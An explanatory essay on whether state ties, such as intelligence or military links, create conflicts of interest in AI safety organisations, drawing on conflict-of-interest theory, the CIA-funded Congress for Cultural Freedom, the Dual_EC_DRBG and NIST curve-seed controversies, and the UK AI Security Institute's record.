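# Perceived State Ties and Conflicts of Interest in AI Safety Organisations

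## Kinds of organisation, kinds of state tie, and what a conflict of interest is

An AI safety organisation is a body whose stated purpose includes reducing harm from advanced artificial intelligence. These organisations test new AI models for dangerous abilities, look for ways to keep AI systems under human control, and advise governments on rules. Many also have links to a state, such as employing former intelligence staff, taking public money, selling to armed forces or being part of a ministry, and critics ask whose interests they serve. Similar questions arise about their links to AI companies and wealthy donors. "Ties" is a loose word for all these links, and a link that matters a great deal in one organisation can be harmless in another.

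### Four kinds of organisation

Government safety institutes are public bodies that test advanced AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has £66 million a year to spend. Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is a division of the Commerce Department and gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

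Non-profit evaluators do comparable work from outside government. METR, which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems, is funded mainly by donations. It takes no money from AI companies, but they give it free access to their models.

Think tanks do research and give policy advice. RAND, an American think tank that studies the risks of advanced AI among other subjects, works for US government agencies, allied governments, foundations and private firms.

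Some companies that build AI models also present themselves as safety-focused. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the usual example. Investors and paying customers fund it.

These categories are a weaker guide to who receives state money than one might expect. The British state fully funds the AI Security Institute, which is itself one of METR's donors. METR also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office, the European Commission's office for AI. A private company can have a defence ministry as a customer.

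### Five kinds of state tie

A state tie is a link to a government, an intelligence agency or an armed force. The examples below are invented and are not meant to look sinister.

| Tie | What the link consists of | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| People | Staff, directors or advisers have worked for the state, or expect to | A retired air force engineer joins a think tank as a researcher |
| Money | A public body gives a grant or donation | A science ministry gives an evaluator a two-year grant to study how AI models fail |
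| Contracts | A public body buys a product or service | A coastguard pays an AI company for software that summarises weather reports |
| Access to secret information | The state lets selected outsiders see classified material | Three employees of an evaluator hold security clearances and attend a briefing on cyberattacks |
| Line of command | An official can instruct the organisation, or appoint and dismiss its head | A minister appoints the director of a testing institute and approves its yearly plan |

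Funding and contracts look alike in a set of accounts, but a contract makes the state a customer, and a supplier that wants more work has to keep it satisfied. Ties through people can involve future jobs as well as past ones. Negotiating a future job while still in public office is widely regarded as a conflict of interest, according to the *Guidelines for Managing Conflict of Interest in the Public Service*, which the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted in 2003. Movement between government and outside jobs is known as the revolving door. It brings skills and knowledge into government, as the OECD also points out, but most OECD countries do not know whether they are containing its risks.

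Access to secrets is the hardest tie for an outsider to assess, because staff with clearances may know things that improve their judgement but be unable to explain that judgement to anyone else. A line of command is usually easier to see, since it appears on an organisation chart. It also gives the state the most control, because an official who can give orders does not need to rely on gratitude or old friendships.

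### Primary and secondary interests

Much of the vocabulary for judging such links comes from medicine, where doctors and researchers have long had dealings with drug companies. In 1993 the political philosopher Dennis Thompson published a definition in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that many medical writers have since adopted. A primary interest is whatever a professional's duties require them to put first, such as a patient's health or the validity of research. A secondary interest is something else they may want, such as money, prestige or a favour for a friend. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which judgement about the primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced" by a secondary one (quoted in Rodwin, *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*). Secondary interests are usually legitimate, and Thompson objected only to their having too much weight.

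In 2009 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine, a scientific advisory body, adjusted the wording. Its definition, in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, covers circumstances that create "a risk" of undue influence on professional judgement or actions. People accused of a conflict often reply that they would never let the money, or the old job, affect their work. Under the 2009 definition that reply doesn't rebut the accusation, because the conflict exists even if their work is unaffected.

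The committee left motives out because outsiders can rarely establish why a person made a decision, and a serious attempt to find out would be intrusive and slow. It also thought that telling critics to judge the work and ignore the circumstances was not enough, because many of the people affected by a decision lack the knowledge to judge it, and those with the knowledge may spot an error only after the damage is done. The argument also applies to AI testing, where a verdict of "safe" can depend on many small choices about what to test and how hard to try.

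Rodwin, a law professor writing in 2018, thinks both versions blur an older and clearer legal idea. In law, a person has a conflict of interest only if they have a duty to serve someone or perform a role, and an incentive or competing loyalty that encourages them to breach that duty. Merely having several interests that pull in different directions is not enough. The familiar case is self-interest, as with a doctor who profits from the medicines he prescribes, but divided loyalty also counts, as with a lawyer who represents two clients and can help one only by harming the other.

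Non-financial interests matter more for state ties than for drug-company money. A former official may have no financial stake in their old agency and still feel a good deal of loyalty to the people there.

The two accounts also differ on clashes between duties. The National Academies call these "conflicts of obligation" and keep them separate from conflicts of interest, because neither duty automatically takes priority. Their example is a doctor who must keep a patient's contagious disease confidential but must also protect the person whom the patient might infect. Rodwin counts dual roles as conflicts of interest. A government institute that must both warn the public about dangerous models and guard state secrets would therefore have a conflict of interest on Rodwin's account, but only a conflict of obligation on the National Academies'. Rodwin's usage fits the public complaint better, since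 an outsider who fears that a warning will go unpublished does not much care whether the reason is a duty or a temptation. The National Academies' distinction is still useful for choosing remedies, because an official can remove a financial interest by selling shares but cannot dispose of a statutory duty in the same way.

Some medical writers want conflicts of interest to include political leanings, allegiance to a school of thought, and even rivalry with colleagues. Rodwin objects that every possible source of bias would then count as a conflict, making the term useless for telling cases apart. A former intelligence officer's belief that strong intelligence services keep people safe may well influence that officer's work, but on this view it is an opinion and can be debated as one. The distinction is fair but not always easy to apply, because opinions and loyalties tend to form in the same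 workplaces.

For AI safety organisations, a conflict of interest is best understood as circumstances that create a risk that another interest will sway judgement about a main duty. Loyalty counts as such an interest, as do money and career.

### Actual, potential and perceived conflicts

The OECD distinguishes between actual, potential and apparent conflicts of interest among public officials. An actual conflict exists when an official has private interests that could improperly influence their present duties. Those interests include affiliations and personal relationships as well as money. A potential conflict would become actual if the official took on certain duties. An apparent conflict exists when outsiders mistakenly think that a private interest could influence the official's work. When a private interest has corrupted a decision, the OECD prefers to call it misconduct or abuse of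 office.

The National Academies object to distinguishing actual from perceived conflicts. They argue that the distinction implies nothing is wrong until somebody has favoured the secondary interest, and that it invites accusations based only on ignorance or a reporter's prior suspicions. In their view, every conflict is partly a matter of appearance, because outsiders never have full information about motives.

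Both worries are reasonable, and a narrower use of the word meets most of them. A perceived conflict is a situation that a reasonable outsider would take for a conflict, whether or not judgement is at risk. So a perceived conflict can also be an actual one, and a rumour among people who have not looked at the facts does not create a perceived conflict. Neither label is an accusation of wrongdoing. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) makes this explicit to the university's researchers, and adds that some conflicts must be eliminated while the university can often manage others.

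Organisations, like individuals, can have conflicts of interest. According to Rodwin, an institutional conflict arises when one organisation performs roles that clash, such as evaluating a medicine while earning income from its sale. A person with a conflict can stand aside from a decision (recusal) and let a colleague take over, but this does not work when the whole organisation has the conflict, because the colleague has it too.

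### When a state tie is a conflict, and when it is not

A hypothetical officer spends twenty years at a signals-intelligence agency, which intercepts communications, and then leaves for private work.

An AI company hires the officer to secure its servers against thieves who want to copy its models. The duty here is to keep intruders out. The old agency has no evident reason to want the thieves to succeed, so loyalty to former colleagues does not pull against the job. There is a state tie, and there is no conflict of interest. (Even this depends on the details. If the company has promised its users that no government will get at their data, and the old agency would like to, the same job contains a conflict after all.)

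Suppose an evaluator hires the same officer to judge whether a model is safe, and the model's developer has sold it to the officer's old agency. The officer has a duty to report failures, but former colleagues may have built a project around the model, and a bad report would embarrass them. The officer may also hope to work with them again.

An agency that depends on a model has good reason to want a harsh test of it, but it may take "safe" to mean that the model works reliably for its own staff. The evaluator may also owe the public a judgement about what the model could do to the people the agency watches. On that question, the officer's loyalty to the agency and duty to the public can diverge, which is enough to create a conflict of interest, however honest the officer is.

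The National Academies grade a conflict's severity by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is more valuable, the relationship is longer and closer, and the person has more freedom in making decisions. The harm depends on how important the primary interest is, how many people the decision affects, and how far anyone can hold the decision-maker to account. The officer's twenty years of service count as a long relationship. A tester has wide discretion over which dangers to look for, and if the results are secret, few people can check them. The conflict would be much milder if the officer had served for six months a decade ago and a second tester with no such past repeated the work from a published protocol.

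The other labels apply if the story changes slightly. If the evaluator employs the officer only to protect its own computers, the conflict is potential, and it becomes actual when the officer joins the testing team. If the officer has withdrawn from the test but a journalist sees the officer's name on the staff list and assumes the officer is taking part, the conflict is apparent.

The same reasoning applies to whole institutions. A testing institute under a minister's command has an institutional conflict when it must publish a verdict on a model that the minister's department has just bought. It has no such conflict when it tests a chatbot for a toymaker in which the department has no stake, even though the minister has just as much control over it. A critic therefore needs to know both an organisation's state ties and what it is supposed to judge.

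### Trust and trustworthiness

According to the National Academies, conflict-of-interest policies are meant to protect the integrity of professional judgement and sustain public confidence in it. A measure that serves one of these purposes may not serve the other.

In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a 2009 lecture, the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust, which people give or withhold, from trustworthiness, which belongs to the person or institution they are assessing and depends on honesty, competence and reliability. Each can exist without the other. Investors gave billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, while some parents refused the MMR vaccine because they mistakenly believed it was riskier than measles. O'Neill concludes that people need evidence they can use to trust the trustworthy and refuse the rest, and that more trust is not a sensible goal in itself.

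O'Neill argues that audits, professional codes and registers of interests can give professionals a reason to behave well and give everyone else evidence for judging them. Some do only one of these. O'Neill uses medical consent forms as an example of a procedure that does little for trust. The doctors are very likely trustworthy, but the law makes them give patients paperwork that few can follow, and a simpler honest account might have earned more trust. School league tables have the opposite fault, because anyone can read them but they rest on doubtful assumptions, such as that an exam mark means the same in every subject.

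An AI safety organisation could adopt a safeguard that improves either its decisions or public trust, but not both. A secret review by experts with security clearances might make a government institute's verdicts more accurate, but the public would have no way of knowing. An online register of staff interests might reassure people without changing any decision. The OECD warns that declaring an interest does not by itself resolve a conflict.

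The distinction also affects what opinion polls can show. O'Neill cites a 2007 British poll in which 90% of people said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. Those figures record attitudes to whole professions and are no evidence that doctors are truthful. They do not even show whom people trust in practice, since a person who is suspicious of bank managers in general may rely on a particular one. Trustworthiness is far harder to measure, not least because untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness.

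People's actions can be a better guide to whom they trust than their words. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, observes that many people who profess to distrust companies and officials still rely on them, whereas those who seriously distrust their tap water boil it or buy bottled water. This test only works when people have an alternative. Someone who dislikes an AI company's links to the military can use a different chatbot, but nobody can opt out of the consequences if a government institute overlooks a dangerous model. People's behaviour is therefore very weak evidence of whether they trust the institute, and polls are nearly the only other evidence available.

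## Why links to intelligence agencies and the military arouse suspicion

An AI safety organisation funded by a health ministry or an intelligence agency has a state tie, but only the intelligence money is likely to cause a scandal. Intelligence agencies work in secret, and some attack the same kinds of computer system they help to protect. They have also misled people about their links to outside organisations. Links to armed forces raise the further worry that an organisation with a reputation for safety will make military AI look safer than it is.

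### Secrecy and the Congress for Cultural Freedom

Outsiders can judge an agreement between an agency and another organisation by its terms or by the organisation's conduct. If the terms are secret, they have only its conduct to go on, and an organisation that has promised to protect the agency's interests may behave exactly like one that happens to share its opinions. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the organisation is independent.

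The usual reply is that secrecy has innocent explanations. For example, an evaluator that tests whether an AI model can help someone build a weapon should not publish the model's most helpful answers. This justifies withholding some test results, but not hiding who pays for the tests.

The Congress for Cultural Freedom, an association of anti-communist writers, scholars and artists, is the classic case of secret state funding. It grew out of a conference in West Berlin in June 1950, and within ten years it had committees in 19 countries and six major journals, including *Encounter* in London. According to *Hearts and Minds* (Warner, 1999), the CIA created the Congress and paid most of its budget. Warner, a CIA historian, wrote the study for readers inside the agency, which released a censored version in 2025.

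European intellectuals would have had little respect for a conference that the US government obviously sponsored, and the Truman administration, already under attack at home as soft on communism, was reluctant to support former communists. *Origins of the Congress for Cultural Freedom, 1949-1950*, an article on the CIA's website, describes covert funding as the answer to both problems. The agency's covert-action office drew up a budget of $50,000 for the conference and bought the American delegates' tickets through intermediaries. Melvin Lasky, the journalist who did much of the organising, did not know that the CIA was involved, but Michael Josselson, who ran the Congress from Paris for almost two decades, was working for the agency.

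It is hard to show that the CIA's money bought opinions. The Congress for Cultural Freedom asked President Eisenhower to spare Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who had been sentenced to death for passing atomic secrets to Moscow, and it protested against racial segregation in Alabama. Josselson thought such criticism made the Congress more credible. Lobster's *The Organising of Intellectual Consensus* says that the CIA promoted and manipulated views that already existed on the left rather than creating them.

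But a funder that doesn't control what a group says can still choose which groups to fund. The CIA stopped funding the Congress's American affiliate in the mid-1950s, after the affiliate became too controversial over Senator Joseph McCarthy. Warner also found that covert money changes the organisation that receives it. The CIA did not create the National Student Association, an American student body, but it secretly funded the group, and most members did not know of the agency's role. Under the influence of CIA money and agents, the association became more active in anti-communist work abroad.

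Rumours about the Congress circulated for years, and many who heard them preferred not to ask. In April 1966 the *New York Times* linked it to the CIA, and several eminent supporters publicly vouched for its independence. The agency cut its ties that September, too late to prevent a scandal. In February 1967 the magazine *Ramparts* exposed the CIA's funding of the student association, and in May a former CIA official wrote that the agency had placed agents in the Congress and at *Encounter*.

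Much of the damage fell on people who had not known about the CIA funding. Ugandan authorities jailed the editor of an affiliated journal as an alleged CIA agent, someone firebombed the house of an editor in Japan, and Stephen Spender, *Encounter*'s British co-editor, resigned. Supporters who said they had suspected something had to explain why they never looked into it, and the rest looked naive.

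The CIA article on the Congress's origins judges the operation daring and effective, and Troy (2002), reviewing Frances Stonor Saunders's critical history *The Cultural Cold War* in the CIA's journal, treats the book's moral outrage as dated. The operation may well have weakened communism's appeal to intellectuals, but that did not help readers of *Encounter* who wanted to know who was behind the magazine. A government committee that reviewed the affair in 1967 suggested that covert funding had fostered "foreign doubts about the independence" of private organisations. It recommended giving public money openly, which the United States did in 1983 by creating the National Endowment for Democracy.

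### Protecting systems and attacking them

The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and also helps to secure American ones. The argument from this double mandate has three steps:

1. The agency's targets and the people it protects often use the same software and technical standards.
2. When the agency finds a weakness in a shared standard, or has a chance to plant one, its protective duty favours a repair and its spying duty favours silence.
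3. Outsiders therefore cannot take its security advice at face value.

Defenders argue that a sensible agency would not plant a flaw in a shared standard, because the flaw would expose the agency's own side. This argument fails if only the agency can use the flaw. The design of Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers, made such a flaw possible.

Computers need random numbers to make secret keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006, with the NSA's encouragement, NIST, the US government's standards body, included a method for generating these numbers in a standard. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) describes the method as much slower than the alternatives and its output as less random.

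The method uses an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them together. Multiplying a point by a whole number means adding together that many copies of it. A computer can do this easily, but if the number is large, nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result. The standard specified two points on the curve, P and Q. The generator holds a secret number, s. At each step it computes the point sQ and releases most of that point's first coordinate as random output. It also computes sP, whose first coordinate becomes the next s.

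Suppose that whoever chose the points had picked a number d and set P = dQ. After seeing a little output, that person could fill in the missing digits by trial and error, recover the point sQ and multiply it by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The result reveals the next secret number, and therefore all later output. Anyone else would have to work out d from P and Q, which nobody can practically do.

The cryptographers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson announced this attack at a conference in 2007, though somebody had already raised the issue in a standards meeting. The attack needs only 32 bytes of output, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a website where researchers collect evidence on the case. Shumow and Ferguson could show only that a backdoor was possible, because they could not find out whether anyone knew d. NIST kept the method in its standard for years afterwards.

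In September 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents suggesting that the agency had sabotaged a random number generator recommended by NIST. The documents describe how the NSA "became the sole editor" of the standard, according to the Benton Institute's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards*. Techdirt's *NIST Finally Removes NSA-Compromised Crypto Algorithm From Random Number Generator Recommendations* (2014) recounts how it emerged that December that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. NIST dropped the generator from its draft guidance in 2014 and made the decision permanent the following year, according to iTnews' *NIST formally chops NSA-tainted random number generator*. The controversy also led NIST to review how it develops cryptographic standards.

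Nobody has published the number d, so there is still no mathematical proof that the NSA had a working backdoor, and Project Bullrun does not try to settle the question. But for most purposes the suspicion was right, because it is very difficult to find an innocent explanation for a method with room for a backdoor, control over the text and a payment to spread an inferior product.

### The seeds of the NIST curves

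The NSA had also supplied starting values, or "seeds", for the elliptic curves in a standard that NIST published in 2000. Those curves now help to secure much of the web. As a safeguard, the procedure put each seed through a hash function, a scrambling calculation whose output is practically impossible to steer, and used the output to set part of the curve's formula. This stopped anyone from choosing a weak curve directly, but someone who knew of a secret weakness could have tried one seed after another until a vulnerable curve turned up.

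According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the NSA gave "no explanation or justification" for its elliptic curve seeds. The security researcher Steve Weis filed a freedom-of-information request for the source material, and NIST replied in 2019 that it had no relevant documents (correspondence in MuckRock's *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*). The best available explanation was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had hashed a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and later forgotten the wording. Solinas died in early 2023, and that year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the original text.

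A team at Anthropic claimed the bounty for the NIST elliptic curve seeds in October 2026. Using the company's Claude model, they found that the seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started from a computer's clock. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, came from a run that began at 01:52:34 GMT on 16 August 1997. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) reports writing a separate program to check the claim.

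Valsorda also calculated how much room for cheating the method leaves. Suppose the NSA could have started the generator at any second in 1997 or 1998 and then picked any of the first 16 suitable curves. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or roughly 2²⁶, and 16 is 2⁴, which gives about 2³⁰ possible choices, or a billion. The discovery therefore rules out a rigging scheme that the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described, which would have used about 2⁷⁰ choices, a trillion times as many.

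About half of the seeds that pass every known test never appeared in the standard, and nobody has found out why. Valsorda suggests a bug might be the cause, and the allowance of 16 curves is large enough to account for deliberate selection at this stage. The finding reveals little about the NSA's intentions in 1997, but it makes a backdoor very unlikely.

Most specialists were not worried even before this. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in 2015 that the NSA was unlikely to have known a weakness that every other researcher had missed for more than 15 years. Other people remained suspicious, and Dual_EC_DRBG gave them a reason to be, as Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*.

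Dual_EC_DRBG and the curves looked much alike to outsiders, because in both cases NIST had published numbers from the NSA and neither agency explained them properly. Suspicion was right about Dual_EC_DRBG but almost certainly wrong about the curves, so a failure to explain is weak evidence of wrongdoing. The failure still did harm, because it left honest work without a defence for 29 years. A group called ECC Brainpool showed an easy alternative in 2005, when it published curves with seeds taken from the digits of π and e, which left much less room for a hidden choice.

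The seeds were also unusually easy to clear of suspicion once somebody had the answer, because anyone can repeat the calculation. It therefore hardly matters that the answer came from a company with government customers of its own. In 1966, the Congress's supporters could offer only their word. Most questions about AI safety organisations are similarly hard to settle. Others may be able to repeat a published test, but no calculation can reveal whether the tester left out an awkward question to please a sponsor.

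Critics can have interests too. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015) reports that in the early 1990s proponents of RSA's patented encryption method claimed that the NSA had put a backdoor in a competing method. Bernstein, another critic, designed a rival to the NIST curves. Neither fact makes a technical criticism wrong, but a reader who considers a defender's employer should give equal attention to a critic's interests.

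### Old loyalties and dependence on access

People who distrust former officials reason that loyalty can outlast a job, so they doubt the officials' independence even when no money is involved.

The argument does not hold for everyone who has worked for an agency. Snowden had worked for the NSA and did it more damage than any outside critic, and in 2024 he condemned OpenAI's appointment of a former NSA director to its board. The argument's strength depends on what the person will be judging. It also gives some reason to prefer documents to personal assurances, since the story about Bob and Jerry was wrong even though the people who told it had no evident wish to deceive anyone.

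People who have never worked for the state can still depend on it for access. An evaluator may need an agency's secret briefings to do its job, and the agency can stop providing them at any time. If the evaluator expects to lose the briefings for criticising the agency, it has a reason to soften its criticism, perhaps without anyone asking. Its published work may then be more favourable to the agency than its private views.

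NIST relied so heavily on the NSA's expertise that the NSA could edit one of its standards and NIST could not account for numbers in another. The effect of CIA funding on the National Student Association was more mixed. A cut in that funding in 1966 caused immediate hardship, yet that August the association's members passed an even harsher resolution against the Vietnam War. Most of them didn't know about the money, so they could hardly have been afraid of losing it. The pressure fell on the few leaders who did know, some of whom were trying to end the CIA relationship.

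An organisation depends less on an agency when it has other sources of information and money, or when the agency needs something in return. An agency that wants a credible outside opinion has a reason to tolerate criticism, as Josselson did. Outsiders can see some of this in published accounts, but they cannot easily tell when a briefing was not given.

### Lending legitimacy to military uses

The public may treat a safety organisation's involvement as a sign that a technology is acceptable. If the organisation tested the technology for one purpose and an army uses it for another, the army benefits from a reassurance that the tests do not support. Organisations that work with armed forces argue that their involvement makes military systems safer, and that if careful people stay away, less careful ones will do the work. This argument depends on the careful people being able to change or stop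 a project.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make the most developed version of the accusation. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, and they argue that AI companies and safety organisations have changed the meaning of safety in a way that lets armed forces accept more danger. In outline, the argument is this:

1. With earlier dangerous technologies, democratic institutions decided how much risk was acceptable, and engineers had to show that a system stayed within the limit.
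2. No democratic institution has set such limits for AI.
3. AI companies and safety organisations have filled the gap with their own tests and terms, which they justify by pointing to a race with China and to speculative catastrophes.
4. These terms resemble those of established safety engineering, so military officials may believe that a system meets standards it has never faced.
5. Armed forces will therefore use AI systems that they would otherwise have rejected as unsafe.

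Khlaaf and Myers West model the first step on the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to that of ordinary life, about 100 deaths a year per million people. He also thought that in a democracy experts should measure risks and let others decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that a company with an AI model to sell is badly placed to do both.

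There is good evidence that AI companies use the language of safety differently from established engineering industries. In those industries, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It shows that the system meets an existing limit. Google DeepMind's safety framework instead describes using a safety case to help set the target. Other AI companies' goals include avoiding "large-scale catastrophe", but they don't define catastrophe or set a numerical limit. By comparison, the most demanding standard industrial safety level allows a protective system to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

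To show the effect on armed forces, they cite Task Force Lima, which the US Defense Department created to determine how to evaluate AI models for military use. The task force chose broad capability tests over traditional safety analysis, and the department then replaced it with a unit for rapid experimentation. They also cite reports that the Israeli military used general-purpose AI models to help identify targets by transcribing and translating intercepted communications in Gaza, although such models were known to be less accurate in Arabic.

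The claim that changed language led to lower military standards is much weaker. Khlaaf and Myers West do not identify any formal military standard that officials relaxed. The reports from Gaza are evidence that an army used unreliable tools, but an army at war has other reasons to hurry, and nothing in the reports links its decisions to the vocabulary of AI safety. Khlaaf and Myers West also quote US Vice-President JD Vance as saying that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, which weakens their argument because it suggests that some of the pressure for speed comes from people who dislike safety language altogether.

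Khlaaf and Myers West group companies with non-profits and government institutes, though most of their examples of altered terms come from companies. They mention Britain's AI Security Institute, which had "Safety" in its name until February 2025, only briefly. A test of whether a model could help a criminal make a weapon measures something different from a test of whether it can translate Arabic reliably. Running the first test does not lower the standard for the second unless somebody treats them as interchangeable. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that capability tests can be useful.

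Claude's work on the curve seeds, a puzzle in cryptography, shows that critics' dismissal of AI's abilities as largely hype is out of date. But their point about reliability still stands, because solving such a puzzle doesn't make a model reliable enough to choose targets. A safety organisation that works with armed forces should say which uses it has tested and which it has not.

### The case for security ties

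The best argument for working with intelligence agencies is that they often learn what attackers are trying to do long before the public does. An evaluator needs this knowledge to find out whether a model could help attackers. Without contacts at these agencies, it may spend its time on dangers that are easy to imagine and miss the ones that are developing.

Agencies also have expertise that is scarce elsewhere. Despite the suspicion, the NIST curves have withstood more than 25 years of attempts to break them, and Valsorda now recommends them over Bernstein's rival design. An agency with a double mandate can evidently do good protective work, but Dual_EC_DRBG shows that it may not always do so. This is a reason to accept its help only in a form that others can check.

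Another argument for government ties is that a safety organisation needs the state's authority. A non-profit evaluator can publish a warning, but it cannot force a company to hand over a model or withdraw one from sale. A state can pass laws requiring both. This supports ties to government in general more than ties to intelligence agencies, since a civilian regulator could hold the same powers. Intelligence agencies matter more when the danger is secret, for instance if a foreign service is trying to steal a model.

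Finally, some people think that dependence on AI companies is the greater danger. Every evaluator depends on somebody for money or access. A company whose model is being tested has a direct financial interest in a favourable result. A state has many interests, at least some of which favour finding faults, and its officials answer to legislatures and courts. Refusing all state support could therefore leave evaluators more dependent on the companies they are supposed to judge. Khlaaf and Myers West oppose much of the military's use of AI, but they lend this argument some support. They want elected bodies to set the limits on risk and armed forces to keep their traditional safety standards, rather than leaving these decisions to companies.

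The argument is strongest when the state has no stake in the product. An agency that relies on a model may want a favourable result as much as the company does, and legislatures and courts can do little about a failure that stays secret. State and commercial influence can also work together. In the Dual_EC_DRBG affair, the NSA paid a private company to spread the method, and the company's customers had no reason to think a state was involved.

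## Official records: government safety institutes in Britain and the United States

Government safety institutes are better documented than most organisations that critics accuse of serving the state. Ministers write letters about them, departments publish their budgets and senior staff biographies, and job advertisements describe their leaders' duties.

Records of this kind are good evidence of formal facts, such as who holds a post, which agencies an institute works with and how much money it gets. There is little point in disputing these facts, since the government itself has admitted them. The records are much weaker evidence of influence. A biography does not show why a minister preferred one candidate to another, and an official's informal request to soften a report may leave no record at all.

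Official pages also go out of date. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's website still listed it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The UK government had announced three months earlier that it was breaking up that department, and under its *Machinery of Government changes* the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the Prime Minister.

### Britain: from taskforce to Security Institute

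The British institute began in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, a team inside government, and became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the idea to a Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. So these companies helped prompt the creation of the institute that would later test them.

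*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding document for the institute, states that only governments can test AI models for dangers to national security, because the work requires "access to very sensitive knowledge". It also promises "publicly accountable evaluations", which is hard to fulfil completely because the public cannot check tests that depend on secret information.

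On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later he explained the change to the chair of the Commons science committee. In that letter Kyle (2025) named the institute's main security partners:

- The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which belongs to the Ministry of Defence, works with the institute's scientists to assess AI abilities that have both civilian and military uses.
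- The National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, contributes expertise on cyberattacks.
- The Laboratory for AI Security Research is another partner, as is the "national security community" in general.
- The Home Office, the interior ministry, would do research on crime with a new criminal misuse team inside the institute.

The letter is also direct evidence that a minister could decide what the institute worked on. Kyle wrote that he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers release them openly. The instruction itself was reasonable.

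### Did the work change?

Kyle told Parliament in a statement on the day of the letter that the institute's new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" (Kyle, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). The institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech, which his department was handling elsewhere.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, called the change a downgrade. Its head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, argued that security and transparency support each other, and that a government that stops asking what data goes into AI models leaves the question to the largest internet companies. The department replied that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards*.

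Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, objected to the British institute's partnership with Dstl, which she took as a sign that the government was turning towards the use of advanced AI in defence. She warned that superficial checks in the name of security could clear these systems before they were ready. She also wanted evaluation that was independent of the AI industry. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, made a third complaint in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). Safety covers things that go wrong by themselves, as in aviation, whereas security usually implies an attacker. The group conceded that a new name may mean little but saw a risk that the institute would narrow its focus.

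The record mostly supports Kyle on the range of subjects. His letter accepted that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from criminals who misuse them. In 2026 the AI Security Institute still listed research on whether AI systems behave as intended, how people can keep control of them, and how they influence people's views. That June it released a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask. None of this is police work or espionage. But the list does not show how staff divide their time, and the criminal misuse team was certainly new.

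The department's reply does not refute Full Fact's objection. If the institute never gave priority to bias, the charity's complaint applies to the institute's whole history, and the renaming only made the omission official. Khlaaf's concern is the hardest to check. In his letter, Kyle describes joint assessments with Dstl and does not mention approving AI for military use, but much of the institute's work with Dstl may be secret. Outsiders could tell whether she was right only if the institute published what it had and had not tested for the armed forces.

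### Who leads the British institute

Oliver Ilott, the founding director of the UK AI Security Institute, left in autumn 2025 for a more senior job in the technology department. Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, replaced him as interim director. The institute confirmed the appointment only after journalists asked about it, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Transformer expected closer partnerships with the intelligence agencies. MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* interpreted the choice as a step away from safety.

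Beaumont's background was public once he was in the post. His official biography, the UK government's *Interim Director*, mentions his work at GCHQ and his role in managing the response to terrorist incidents. It also describes him as "previously" a senior national security leader, which made the tie appear to have ended. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that he returned to GCHQ in August 2026.

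If Beaumont expected to return to GCHQ, he had a career there to protect as well as old loyalties. No public evidence shows that he expected to return or that he ever softened a finding for GCHQ's benefit. Like the NSA, GCHQ is responsible for both spying and cybersecurity, so a conflict was most likely over findings that hindered its spying.

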